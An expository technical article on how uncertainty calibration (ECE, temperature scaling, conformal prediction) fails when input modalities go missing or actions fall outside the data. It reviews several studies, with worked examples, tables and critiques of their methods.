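# Calibration of uncertainty estimates when sensors are missing or actions are new

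## What calibration means, and how a lost sensor or a new action can break it

Many predictive models estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. A medical classifier may give the probability that its diagnosis is right, and a model of house prices may give a range around its predicted price. Calibration is the agreement between these estimates and the model's actual errors. If a calibrated classifier attaches 80% confidence to each of a thousand predictions, about 800 of them should be right. People use these estimates to decide which predictions need a second look, but this doesn't work when the model is confident and wrong. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian detector is unsure, and a diagnostic system that should pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

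Developers usually check calibration on held-out data that resemble the training data. Later, an input may be missing because a camera fails or a patient never had the blood test, or someone may use the model to predict the results of actions that are rare or absent in its data. A model that passes the usual check can still fail badly in either situation, mostly because of what the check averages over.

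### Measuring calibration

Write $\hat{Y}$ for the label a classifier predicts, $\hat{P}$ for the confidence it attaches and $Y$ for the true label. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

No finite test set allows a direct check of this, since confidence is a continuous number and hardly any two cases share the same value. The usual workaround sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of correct predictions. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

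$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of test cases, $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases fall in a bin with 95% average confidence and 90% accuracy, and the other 400 in a bin with 70% confidence and 68% accuracy. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 3.8%.

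For a model that predicts a quantity, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction interval contains the true value. Intervals with a nominal level of 90% should have 90% coverage.

Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning has an ECE of zero, but her forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about classifiers that output the base rate for every case. A better forecaster might announce 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and be right about both figures. The two forecasters are equally well calibrated, but the second one's forecasts are sharper, meaning closer to 0% or 100%.

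The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). It depends on both properties, and lower scores are better. It equals the variability of the outcome, minus a term for how far the forecasts usefully depart from the base rate, plus a term for miscalibration. The first forecaster scores 0.21 − 0 + 0 = 0.21, and the second scores 0.21 − 0.12 + 0 = 0.09.

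For intervals, the counterpart of sharpness is width. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the extreme case of a procedure that uses no data and returns the entire number line with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise. Its coverage is exactly 90% for every input. So when a repair restores coverage after a sensor fails, we should also report the width of the new intervals. Some widening is right, since the model now has less information, but we need to find out how much.

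### Temperature scaling, and what happens to it when the data shift

Temperature scaling is the best-known fix for a miscalibrated classifier. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a single positive number $T$ before the conversion. A $T$ above 1 flattens the probabilities, which lowers confidence. The developer picks the $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the held-out labels. Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so it doesn't affect accuracy.

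Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling for calibration in 2017 and presented evidence that the more accurate networks of the time were overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer image classifier had an ECE of 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for a much older five-layer design. Temperature scaling reduced the large network's ECE to 1.26%. They did not claim to know the cause of the overconfidence, but suggested a plausible mechanism: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. This work assumed that training, validation and test data come from the same distribution. Two years later, Ovadia and colleagues tested calibration without that assumption by applying 16 kinds of distortion at five intensities to image test sets. Calibration worsened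 with intensity under every method they tried. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with ten classes, the temperature-scaled network had an ECE of 18.0% or more on a quarter of the distorted versions. The corresponding figure was 28.8% for the network without temperature scaling and 11.0% for an ensemble that averaged ten separately trained networks. Later work has continued to use temperature scaling but has qualified the 2017 findings. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that other studies corroborated some of them, and uses temperature scaling partly to remove differences in overall confidence that can hide trends between models. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) still uses temperature scaling as its main benchmark.

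One experiment by Ovadia and colleagues comes close to a failing sensor. They trained a model to predict clicks on online advertisements from 13 numerical and 26 categorical inputs, then replaced categorical values with random ones at increasing rates. The median ECE across the corrupted versions was 9.7% without any correction and 11.3% with temperature scaling, so temperature scaling made calibration worse. A temperature fitted on intact inputs corrects the model's confidence on those inputs, and there is no reason to expect the same correction to work when some inputs are random.

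### Split conformal prediction

Unlike temperature scaling, split conformal prediction comes with a guarantee, and it works with any model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) presents it as a short recipe. For a model $f$ that predicts a number, the steps are as follows.

1. Fit $f$ on one part of the data and set aside $n$ further cases for calibration.
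2. Score each calibration case by its absolute error, $|y - f(x)|$.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. Here $\alpha$ is the tolerated rate of misses and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
4. For each new case, output the interval from $f(x) - q$ to $f(x) + q$.

Say the model predicts journey times, there are 99 calibration trips, and the operator wants 90% intervals. The position is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error is seven minutes, every future prediction gets a margin of seven minutes either way. If the position exceeds the number of calibration trips $n$, as it does with eight trips and 90% intervals, the margin is infinite.

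The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that calibration and test cases could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. Cases drawn independently from one source satisfy this assumption, and so do cases dealt from a shuffled pack. The error on the next trip is then equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors, so it is among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. The formula uses $n+1$ because the ranking includes the new case. Coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no two scores tie, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model produces a large $q$.

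The guarantee is an average over both the calibration sets one might have drawn and the cases to which the intervals apply. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent data without ties, the coverage from one particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. At the 90% level, the standard deviation is about three percentage points with 99 calibration cases and about 1.3 with 499. More data of the same kind reduces this variation between calibration sets, but it does not help with variation in coverage across cases.

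### How an average hides a lost sensor

Suppose a system has all its sensors in 95% of cases and lacks one in the other 5%. Its nominal 95% intervals contain the truth in 96% of the complete cases and in 76% of the incomplete ones. Overall coverage is then

$$0.95 \times 0.96 + 0.05 \times 0.76 = 0.912 + 0.038 = 0.95.$$

| | Cases out of 10,000 | Coverage | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sensors present | 9,500 | 96% | 380 |
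| One sensor missing | 500 | 76% | 120 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 95% | 500 |

The overall figure matches the target exactly, but misses are six times as frequent among the incomplete cases. Exchangeability holds here, and the result is consistent with the theorem. The radius $q$ comes from a sorted list in which nineteen of every twenty scores are from complete cases, so it fits those cases better than the incomplete ones. An interval whose width varies from case to case could do better, but only if the method that sets the width adjusts it correctly for the missing sensor.

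A 95% average allows a group's coverage to be much lower than 76%. The intervals could miss the truth in every incomplete case and still reach 95% if they contained it in every complete one. Any group that makes up no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the cases can have zero coverage without breaking the guarantee.

ECE can miss the same problem, because it groups cases only by confidence, regardless of which inputs were present. Suppose a classifier assigns 80% confidence to every case, and its accuracy is 81% on complete cases and 61% on incomplete ones. If 95% of cases are complete, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 0.61 = 80%, so its ECE is zero.

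The figures also depend on how often the sensor fails. Suppose it fails in 5% of calibration cases, but a fault in the field raises the rate to 50%. Coverage then drops to 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.76 = 86%, or to 76% if the sensor fails permanently. Either change means the calibration and test cases are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual input. When the inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees coverage at every input value, whatever the distribution, must return infinitely long intervals with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage can still be guaranteed for each of a limited number of groups, and the modality mask, which records which kinds of input are present, defines such groups. *Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression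 with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) calibrates separately within each group, under the name Mondrian or stratified calibration.

### Missing information and a changed question

A missing modality leaves the model with less information about the same case. Suppose a vehicle estimates the distance to a pedestrian from a camera and from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It might estimate the distance to within half a metre with both sensors, and to within two metres with lidar alone. Both margins can be correct given the available inputs. The target changes from $P(Y \mid X_1, X_2)$, the distribution of the distance $Y$ given both inputs, to $P(Y \mid X_2)$, its distribution given lidar alone, which is usually wider. If the model receives a blank image from the camera, it may keep producing half-metre margins, which are then too narrow.

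Researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the ambiguity that remains in the outcome for a given input. Losing the camera mostly adds aleatoric uncertainty, because the remaining input is compatible with more outcomes. More training data would not restore the lost precision, but turning the camera back on would. The loss also adds epistemic uncertainty if the model has never trained on lidar alone.

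A new action poses a different problem from a lost sensor. Every sensor may be working, and the model has as much information about the present state as before, but it now has to predict what will happen if the robot takes the new action. Models that predict the next observation from the current state and an action are called world models. The rule a system uses to choose its actions is its policy, and when the policy changes, so does the mix of predictions the model has to make.

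Sometimes the new mix contains only familiar questions in new proportions. Suppose a robot arm moved slowly in 90% of its calibration data and fast in 10%, and the model's intervals cover 95% of slow movements and 45% of fast ones. Average coverage is 90%. If a new controller reverses the proportions, coverage falls to 50%, even though the model and the physics haven't changed. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured a similar drop on recorded movements of a real robot arm. When they gave larger movements more weight in the data, prediction sets meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time did so in 55.0% of cases. This preprint tested only one model on a small pool of recordings, but the arithmetic is the same as in the sensor example, with actions in place of sensor patterns.

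Shifts like this stay within the support, the set of states and actions that the training or calibration data could have contained. The calibration data include some fast movements, so the model's errors on them are known. Weighted calibration gives those errors more weight so that the mix of fast and slow movements matches the new policy. In the example, each fast movement would have a weight of nine and each slow one a weight of one ninth.

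Reweighting fails outside the support of the calibration data. If the arm has never thrown an object, the data contains no errors from throws, and the weight for a throw would have zero in its denominator. Mittal and Gupta formally require that any state or action possible under the new policy also had some probability under the old one. The existing calibration data therefore cannot guarantee coverage for a throw. A guarantee would require either an assumption about how throwing resembles the recorded movements or data from some throws.

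Even inside the support, reweighting also requires that the same state and action lead to the same distribution of outcomes under both policies. Records of human behaviour can violate this condition. Suppose a driver brakes because she sees a child whom the car's camera did not capture. A model trained on such drives may correctly learn that, in the records, braking tends to precede a child in the road. This association disappears when a planner brakes for unrelated reasons. The planner's braking is an intervention, an action set by a controller rather than merely observed in the data, and reweighting the old records cannot correct for the difference.

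When an action lies outside the support, the remaining safeguard is for the model's own epistemic uncertainty to rise, so that the system can decline or ask for help. Early evidence on classifiers was discouraging. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on images of handwritten digits and tested them on a data set where none of the ten digit labels could be right, most methods still produced high confidence.

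Sensor patterns can also fall outside the support. A system with ten kinds of input has 1,023 patterns with at least one input present, and a data set of ordinary size will contain many of them only a few times or not at all.

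## Prediction intervals after text or images are removed

When a whole modality is missing, a model's prediction intervals lose coverage and have to widen to recover it. Azizi measured both effects on four datasets, each combining tabular data with text, images or both.

- Swiss rents: 11,105 apartment listings with descriptions, photographs and satellite views. The model predicts the logarithm of the rent.
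- Mercari: 50,000 items from an online marketplace, with their names and descriptions. The model predicts the logarithm of the price.
- Pawpularity: about 9,900 photographs of pets. The model predicts a popularity score.
- IMDB-WIKI: about 38,000 photographs of faces. The text is the person's name, the table holds gender, the year of the photograph and a face-detection score, and the model predicts age.

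Pretrained networks turned the text and images into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Azizi trained a model made of decision trees on the table and the embeddings together, and repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the data into training, tuning and calibration sets. The target coverage was 95%. Azizi removed text or images by setting their embedding values to zero in every calibration and test case, and always kept the table. The model had trained only on complete cases and received no signal that the zeros meant a missing input.

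All three calibration rules compared put a fixed margin on either side of the same prediction, but they calculate it from different errors. The full-data rule uses errors on complete calibration cases. The pooled rule copies the calibration set once for each combination of modalities that can be removed, then calculates one margin from the errors on all the copies. The mask-matched rule uses only errors on the copy with the same modalities removed as in the test case.

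| Dataset | Removed | Full-data coverage | Pooled coverage | Mask-matched coverage | Extra width, mask-matched over full-data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss rents | text | 90.7% | 96.6% | 94.2% | 21.1% |
| Swiss rents | images | 86.6% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 40.7% |
| Swiss rents | both | 79.0% | 91.8% | 94.6% | 71.2% |
| Mercari | text | 93.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 12.5% |
| Pawpularity | images | 93.8% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 13.5% |
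| IMDB-WIKI | text | 95.0% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 0.6% |
| IMDB-WIKI | images | 75.9% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 123.2% |
| IMDB-WIKI | both | 75.8% | 93.3% | 95.3% | 125.0% |

Removing an input harms the prediction intervals more when the model relied on it more. In IMDB-WIKI, removing the text has almost no effect because a name gives little information about a person's age. When the photograph is removed, intervals calibrated on the full data miss the true age in almost a quarter of cases.

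The pooled rule has the same averaging problem on a smaller scale. Its three coverage figures for IMDB-WIKI average 95.5%, but it uses the same margin for one easy mask and two hard ones. The intervals are twice as wide as necessary when only the name is missing, and slightly too narrow when the photograph is missing. Azizi claims no guarantee for this rule on Swiss rents or IMDB-WIKI, because the pool contains several copies of each case, which are not independent. The pooled and mask-matched rules are identical on Mercari and Pawpularity, because those datasets have only one modality to remove.

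With complete inputs, the Swiss rent intervals had an average width of 0.714 on the log scale across three kinds of predictor. For a predicted rent of 2,000 francs, an interval of that width runs from about 1,400 to 2,860 francs. An interval 71.2% wider on that scale runs from about 1,090 to 3,690 francs. The wider interval has the right coverage, but a prospective tenant would learn little from it.

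### Calibration within a stratum

Mask-matched calibration is a special case of stratified calibration, in which the developer divides the possible cases into strata and runs split conformal prediction separately in each. A new case gets the margin computed for its stratum. Stratified calibration is also called Mondrian calibration, after the painter Piet Mondrian, according to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020).

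Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that the guarantee holds within each stratum, for much the same reason that ordinary split conformal prediction works on average. Suppose 60 of 1,000 calibration cases lack a camera image, and a new case lacks one too. If all 1,001 cases are exchangeable, the 61 without an image are also exchangeable among themselves, because swapping any two of them doesn't change which cases lack an image. The new case's error is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 61. For 95% coverage, the margin is the 58th smallest of the 60 calibration errors, since 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, which rounds up to 58. The new error is no larger than this margin with probability at least 58/61, or 95.1%.

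This argument holds only if the rule for assigning strata doesn't depend on the calibration errors. Suppose a developer looks at those errors, moves the worst cases into a stratum labelled "difficult" and calibrates the rest separately, so that the remaining errors are all small. A new case has no known error yet, so it may be assigned to the other stratum and get a margin that is too narrow. Swapping it with a calibration case could change which stratum each belongs to, so the proof fails. A developer can still use data to choose the strata, provided the data are separate from the calibration set.

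Each stratum also needs enough calibration cases. With $n$ of them, the 95% margin is the error in position $\lceil 0.95(n+1) \rceil$, which exists only if

$$0.95(n+1) \le n, \quad \text{so} \quad 0.95 \le 0.05n, \quad \text{so} \quad n \ge 19.$$

With exactly 19 cases, the margin for a 95% interval is the largest of the 19 errors. With 18, the margin must be infinite, because a new error exceeds all 18 with probability 1/19, or 5.3%, which is more than the allowed 5%. The minimum is 9 cases for 90% intervals and 99 for 99% intervals. In a stratum with fewer cases than the minimum, including an empty one, the interval is the whole number line, which is valid but useless. Merging a small stratum with a larger one gives a finite interval but loses the separate guarantee for each.

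Coverage is still unreliable in a stratum with only 19 cases. About 14% of calibration sets of that size produce intervals with true coverage below 90%. Azizi calculates that keeping the standard deviation of coverage to two percentage points takes roughly 120 calibration cases, and keeping it to one point takes 475. A system with ten modalities has 1,023 possible masks, so even the minimum of 19 cases per mask requires 19,437 cases, assuming they are spread perfectly evenly.

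### Why the strata can't shrink to single inputs

If coverage by group is better than coverage on average, it's natural to want smaller groups, down to the individual. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who tells each patient how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. Each patient would prefer a range with a 95% chance of being right for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms, not just for patients on average.

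No method can give a useful coverage guarantee for each individual input without assumptions about the data, because the calibration data almost never contain another patient with exactly the same values. Similar patients help only if similar inputs lead to similar outcomes, and a guarantee that holds for every possible distribution can't assume that.

Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. Ordinary 99.5% intervals are a crude way to meet it. They miss in at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss falls in the same tenth of the population, that tenth has a miss rate of at most 5%. These intervals are usually much wider than 95% intervals, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better, because "every group" includes any collection of patients, however arbitrary.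 A short list of groups drawn up in advance, such as a set of masks, doesn't have this problem.

Vovk notes that the impossibility result concerns inputs with zero probability of occurring exactly, whereas a mask that occurs in 2% of cases will appear repeatedly. However, Zaffran, Josse and colleagues (2024) prove in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Missing Covariates* that a method that guarantees coverage for every mask under any distribution must usually return uninformative intervals for masks that hardly ever appear in the data. This is a general form of the problem with small strata. Avoiding it requires either more data with the rare mask or an assumption about why inputs go missing.

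### Making calibration cases by hiding inputs

An earlier paper by the same group, *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023), takes the second route for tables with missing entries. A common approach is to fill each gap with a plausible value and then predict as usual. The paper proves that split conformal prediction keeps its average coverage after this step, whatever the reason for the gaps, as long as the filling procedure treats all cases alike. But in a simulation with three variables and a 90% target, coverage fell far below the target for every mask that hid the most predictive variable.

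They also derived how wide the intervals should be in a simple case. Suppose the outcome is a weighted sum of normally distributed variables plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and one variable with weight $\beta$ is missing. The narrowest valid 95% interval has width

$$2 \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{\beta^2 v + \sigma^2},$$

where $v$ is the variance that remains in the missing variable once the others are known. Take $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $v = 0.25$. Losing a variable with weight 2 makes the interval 41% wider, and losing one with weight 0.5 makes it only 3% wider. A variable that the others already predict well has a small $v$, so losing it costs little even if its weight is large. The Swiss rent and IMDB-WIKI models are not linear, but the formula helps to explain why the cost of a missing modality varies so much.

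Zaffran and colleagues hide values in the calibration data to get the right interval width for each mask. Suppose a new patient's blood pressure and heart rate are missing. The method can use calibration patients who have complete records, or who lack only the heart rate, by hiding whichever of those two values they have. It can't use a patient whose age is missing, because the new patient's age is known. The margin comes from the errors on the altered records. A second version of the method keeps every calibration patient, including those who lack more values than the new patient does, which tends to make the intervals wider than necessary.

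Azizi's mask-matched rule does the same with whole modalities. It provides many more calibration cases than waiting for naturally incomplete ones, because 2,000 complete listings give 2,000 calibration cases for every mask. But unlike stratified calibration on naturally incomplete cases, it assumes that complete cases with an input removed resemble cases that really lack that input. Zaffran and colleagues' proof assumes that values go missing completely at random, as when a device fails for reasons unrelated to the patient, and that the mask gives no further information about the outcome.

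They also tested the method on records with real missing values, from 28,855 severely injured patients in the French TraumaBase registry. The task was to predict a patient's platelet level on arrival at hospital from seven variables, which were missing in up to 24% of cases. For each mask they examined, hiding values brought coverage closer to the 90% target than calibrating all patients together, and narrowed the average interval. This is better evidence for practical use than a simulation. However, they left out seven masks with 200 patients or fewer, and a method like this would be most useful for rare masks.

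In their 2024 simulations, Zaffran and colleagues found that a generalized version of the method kept its coverage in 16 settings where the gaps depended on the input values. It failed when the mask carried information about the outcome, unless the filled-in values were accurate enough. Other researchers have tried to weaken the assumption formally. In *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, Fan, Park and colleagues (2025) fill the gaps in the calibration data, apply the new case's mask, and then reweight the errors to correct for the reason the values were missing. They prove coverage for each mask under general patterns of missingness. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) instead shares information between masks and offers an approximate guarantee, with an error that depends on how well the shared model tells a given mask from the others.

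### Disagreement between single-modality predictors

Even with every input present, some cases are harder than others. The photographs of an apartment may suggest a high rent while the description suggests a low one. Azizi trains a separate predictor for each modality and uses the standard deviation of their predictions as a disagreement score $d$. In place of a fixed margin $q$, the method then uses

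$$q\sqrt{1 + \gamma d^2},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly disagreement widens the interval. The developer chooses $\gamma$ on the tuning data, and the calibration step divides each error by the same square root before computing $q$. Cases with more disagreement get wider intervals, and the guarantee of average coverage still holds.

The gains were consistent but small. Azizi compared this method with ordinary calibration in 60 runs, across four datasets, three kinds of predictor and five seeds. The intervals were narrower on average in 39 runs, equally wide in 13 and wider in 8. The mean width fell by 3.5% on Swiss rents, 1.7% on Pawpularity and 0.4% on IMDB-WIKI, and didn't change on Mercari. In the third of cases with the most disagreement, coverage rose from 92.3% to 93.7%. Stratified calibration, with the three levels of disagreement as strata, raised it to 94.8% but widened the intervals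 for those cases.

The score becomes unreliable when modalities are missing. Suppose the predictors for the table, the name and the photograph estimate a person's age at 30, 40 and 50. The score, which is the standard deviation of these estimates, is 8.2 years. Removing the name raises it to 10 years, although the name carried almost no information about age. Removing the photograph as well leaves only the estimate of 30, and the standard deviation of a single number is zero. The method would then give its narrowest margin to the case with the least information. In Azizi's experiments, the full-data rule also had its lowest coverage on cases with only the table.

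Azizi recognizes this and tests the score only on complete inputs. Stratifying by mask would make a score of zero harmless, since every table-only case would have the same score and the margin would come from the errors in that stratum. The paper defines a combination of the score and stratification but doesn't test it. The score has another weakness when several modalities are present, because predictors that rely on similar information can agree and all be wrong.

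### Artificial masks and zeroed inputs

Azizi's main result, that mask-matched calibration restores coverage to about 95%, comes from favourable conditions. Each row of the table above is a separate experiment in which every calibration and test case lacks the same modalities. The mask-matched rule is then ordinary split conformal prediction on altered data, so the theorem implies coverage near 95%. No experiment mixes several masks in one test set, and the smallest calibration set has 1,586 cases, far above the minimum of 19. The experiments are more informative about how far coverage misses 95% under the full-data rule and how wide the intervals must be to restore it.

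The rule also works only if the mask correctly records which inputs are missing. A missing photograph is easy to detect, but a stuck camera may keep sending its last image, and a listing's text field may contain a single meaningless word. If the system treats such a case as complete, it applies the full-data margin and makes no correction. The reason an input is missing also matters, for example if landlords tend to leave out photographs of shabby apartments, which also have lower rents.

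Setting the features to zero is only one way to represent a missing input, and it may account for part of the reported increase in interval width. On IMDB-WIKI, the age intervals had an average width of 40.6 years across three kinds of predictor when inputs were complete. If the intervals in the missing-modality experiment started near that width, an increase of 125% would bring them to about 91 years. The normalized widths in the paper imply that the ages in the test set span about the same range. Always quoting the middle 95% of ages, without using any inputs, would give a narrower interval with similar coverage. By this rough calculation, lost information can't explain the whole increase. Replacing a face with zeros probably also makes the model's predictions much less accurate, which requires a wider margin.

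In a second experiment on Swiss rents, Azizi used a different predictor and standardized the features first, which makes zero the average value. With only the table left, coverage under the full-data rule fell to 92.1%, compared with 79.0% in the main experiment, and the repair widened the intervals by 14% instead of 71%. The more sensible zeros may not explain the difference, because the predictor and the embeddings also changed, and this predictor's intervals were wide to begin with.

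Instead of zeroing a missing modality, a developer could fill the gap with an average or an estimate from the other inputs, give the model a mask that marks what is missing, train it on incomplete cases, or switch to a model that never used that modality. Zaffran and colleagues got similar results whether they filled gaps with a constant, an average or a model's estimate. But their models had been trained on incomplete cases and received the mask as an input, so the choice may still matter for a model trained only on complete data. Azizi's method already includes a table-only predictor, which it needs for the disagreement score, but the missing-modality experiment doesn't use it as a fallback. We therefore can't tell from that experiment how much of the extra width a better-suited model would avoid.

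## Classifiers that stay confident after losing an input

The intervals in the previous section had margins fixed in advance, so they could not widen when an input disappeared. A classifier calculates a new confidence for every case, so its confidence can change when an input is missing. In *Calibrating Multimodal Learning*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers often became more confident after losing an input, although we would expect them to become less confident with less information.

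The violating ranking rate is the share of comparisons in which a classifier's confidence (its highest class probability) rises after it loses a modality. Modalities are removed at random from each complete test case, one at a time until only one remains, and confidence is compared before and after each removal.

Two of their classifiers can run on incomplete inputs. CPM-Nets builds one representation from the available inputs, and MIWAE fills in the missing ones first. The table shows the violating ranking rate for each, with ordinary training and with a penalty that Ma and colleagues designed to reduce it.

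| Dataset | CPM-Nets | CPM-Nets with penalty | MIWAE | MIWAE with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23.4% | 12.6% | 39.2% | 8.4% |
| Faces | 39.2% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.6% | 3.2% | 33.8% | 30.0% |
| Birds | 2.8% | 2.2% | 23.2% | 20.2% |
| Animals | 44.4% | 29.0% | 12.5% | 8.6% |

A third classifier, MMTM, recognizes indoor scenes from colour and depth images. It can't run with an input missing, so the input was corrupted instead, for example with strong noise. Its confidence rose in 58.1% of comparisons on one dataset and 57.1% on another.

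Ma and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the classifiers rely too heavily on one input. When they trained MMTM repeatedly with different random seeds, the violating ranking rate on both datasets correlated above 0.9 with a measure of this reliance. The dominant input differed from case to case, so reducing one modality's weight everywhere would not solve the problem.

Some of these datasets model a lost sensor poorly. In the animal dataset, for example, the two "modalities" are features that two image networks extracted from the same photograph.

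### The penalty and two variants

The penalty is an extra term in the training loss. If $S$ is a set of inputs and $T$ is a smaller set from the same case, the term is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{conf}(x_T) - \text{conf}(x_S)\bigr).$$

A classifier that is 90% confident with a photograph alone and 70% confident with the photograph and a caption gets a penalty of 0.2. If adding the caption raises its confidence from 60% to 70%, the penalty is zero. Without the cut-off at zero, training could always reduce the penalty by lowering confidence on the smaller set of inputs, and in a test this produced extremely low confidences for single inputs. Training can also reduce the penalty by raising confidence on the complete inputs. To avoid encouraging confident errors, Ma and colleagues don't apply the penalty when the prediction from complete inputs is wrong.

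The penalty lowered the violating ranking rate in all twelve comparisons. This is weak evidence of better calibration, because the paper doesn't report ECE and the rate doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right. The paper presents this as an advantage because the rate can be measured without labels, but a classifier that gave 70% confidence to every case, whatever its inputs, would have a perfect rate of zero.

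Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, apply the same idea to the model's error instead of its confidence. Their model has a separate network for each modality and a further network that weights the outputs of those present. The penalty is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \text{loss}(x_S) - \text{loss}(x_T)\bigr),$$

so it applies when the model does worse with more inputs. The loss depends on the true label, so becoming more confident in a wrong answer increases it.

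The method was tested on BraTS 2018, a collection of brain scans used for outlining three tumour regions. Each patient has four types of MRI scan, which gives 15 possible combinations of available scans. The "counterintuitive rate" is the share of comparisons in which the outline was more accurate with fewer scans. The penalty reduced this rate from 10.5% to 7.2% for the enhancing tumour, from 30.9% to 28.2% for the tumour core and from 3.9% to 3.8% for the whole tumour.

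Li and colleagues also measured ECE, and included a version of their model trained with a confidence penalty like the one from 2023.

| Training | ECE, enhancing tumour | ECE, tumour core | ECE, whole tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3.34% | 3.86% | 3.98% |
| Confidence penalty | 3.17% | 3.86% | 3.61% |
| Loss penalty | 3.15% | 3.75% | 3.55% |

Both penalties helped a little, by at most 0.43 percentage points. A second measure, the calibration gap calculated separately for each class, got worse under the confidence penalty for two of the three regions (from 13.4% to 14.8% and from 11.0% to 11.6%) but improved for all three under the loss penalty. The figures come from a validation set of about 57 patients and are averaged over all 15 masks, so we can't tell from them whether calibration improved for any particular missing scan.

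The most recent variant, for detecting errors, is from *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). Liu, Dong and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize actions in video clips from the images and from optical flow, which records the motion between frames. One classifier uses each modality alone, and another uses both. They call it "confidence degradation" when the combined prediction is less confident than at least one of the separate ones. On four datasets, degradation was more common among wrong predictions than among correct ones, by 22.0% to 52.4%.

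Liu and colleagues penalize degradation, where the combined confidence, $\text{conf}$, is lower than the confidence from a single modality, $\text{conf}_k$. The penalty is the average of $\max(0, \text{conf}_k - \text{conf})$ over the modalities $k$. They also create artificial failures by swapping parts of the two modalities' features, and train the model to be less confident on them. On HMDB51, which has 51 action classes, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 52% of wrong ones after ordinary training and 42% after training with the full method.

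### Two sensors that disagree

The argument for penalizing confidence comes from information theory. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once the inputs $X$ are known, and it can't rise when inputs are added:

$$H(Y \mid X_1, X_2) \le H(Y \mid X_1).$$

Ma and colleagues use an equivalent statement about mutual information and conclude that a trustworthy classifier should never be more confident with fewer inputs. In their supplement, Liu and colleagues prove the inequality and call confidence degradation "theoretically inconsistent". But the inequality holds only on average, and an extra input can raise uncertainty in individual cases.

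Suppose a question has the answer yes in half of all cases. Sensor A is right 90% of the time and sensor B 80% of the time, and their errors are independent given the true answer. If A reads yes and B reads no, the probability of yes is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} = 69\%.$$

With A alone, it would be 90%. Both figures are calibrated, as we can see by following 1,000 cases in which A reads yes.

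| | Cases | True answer is yes | Calibrated confidence in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reads yes, B unknown | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| A reads yes, B reads yes | 740 | 720 | 97% |
| A reads yes, B reads no | 260 | 180 | 69% |

Adding B reduces the average entropy from 0.47 to 0.36 bits, as the theorem requires. In the 260 cases where the sensors disagree, it rises to 0.89 bits.

A classifier that used both sensors perfectly would therefore have a violating ranking rate of 26%, since removing either sensor raises confidence whenever the two disagree. That is higher than many of the rates Ma and colleagues measured before adding the penalty. We can't tell whether a rate of 26% is a fault without knowing how often the inputs really conflict.

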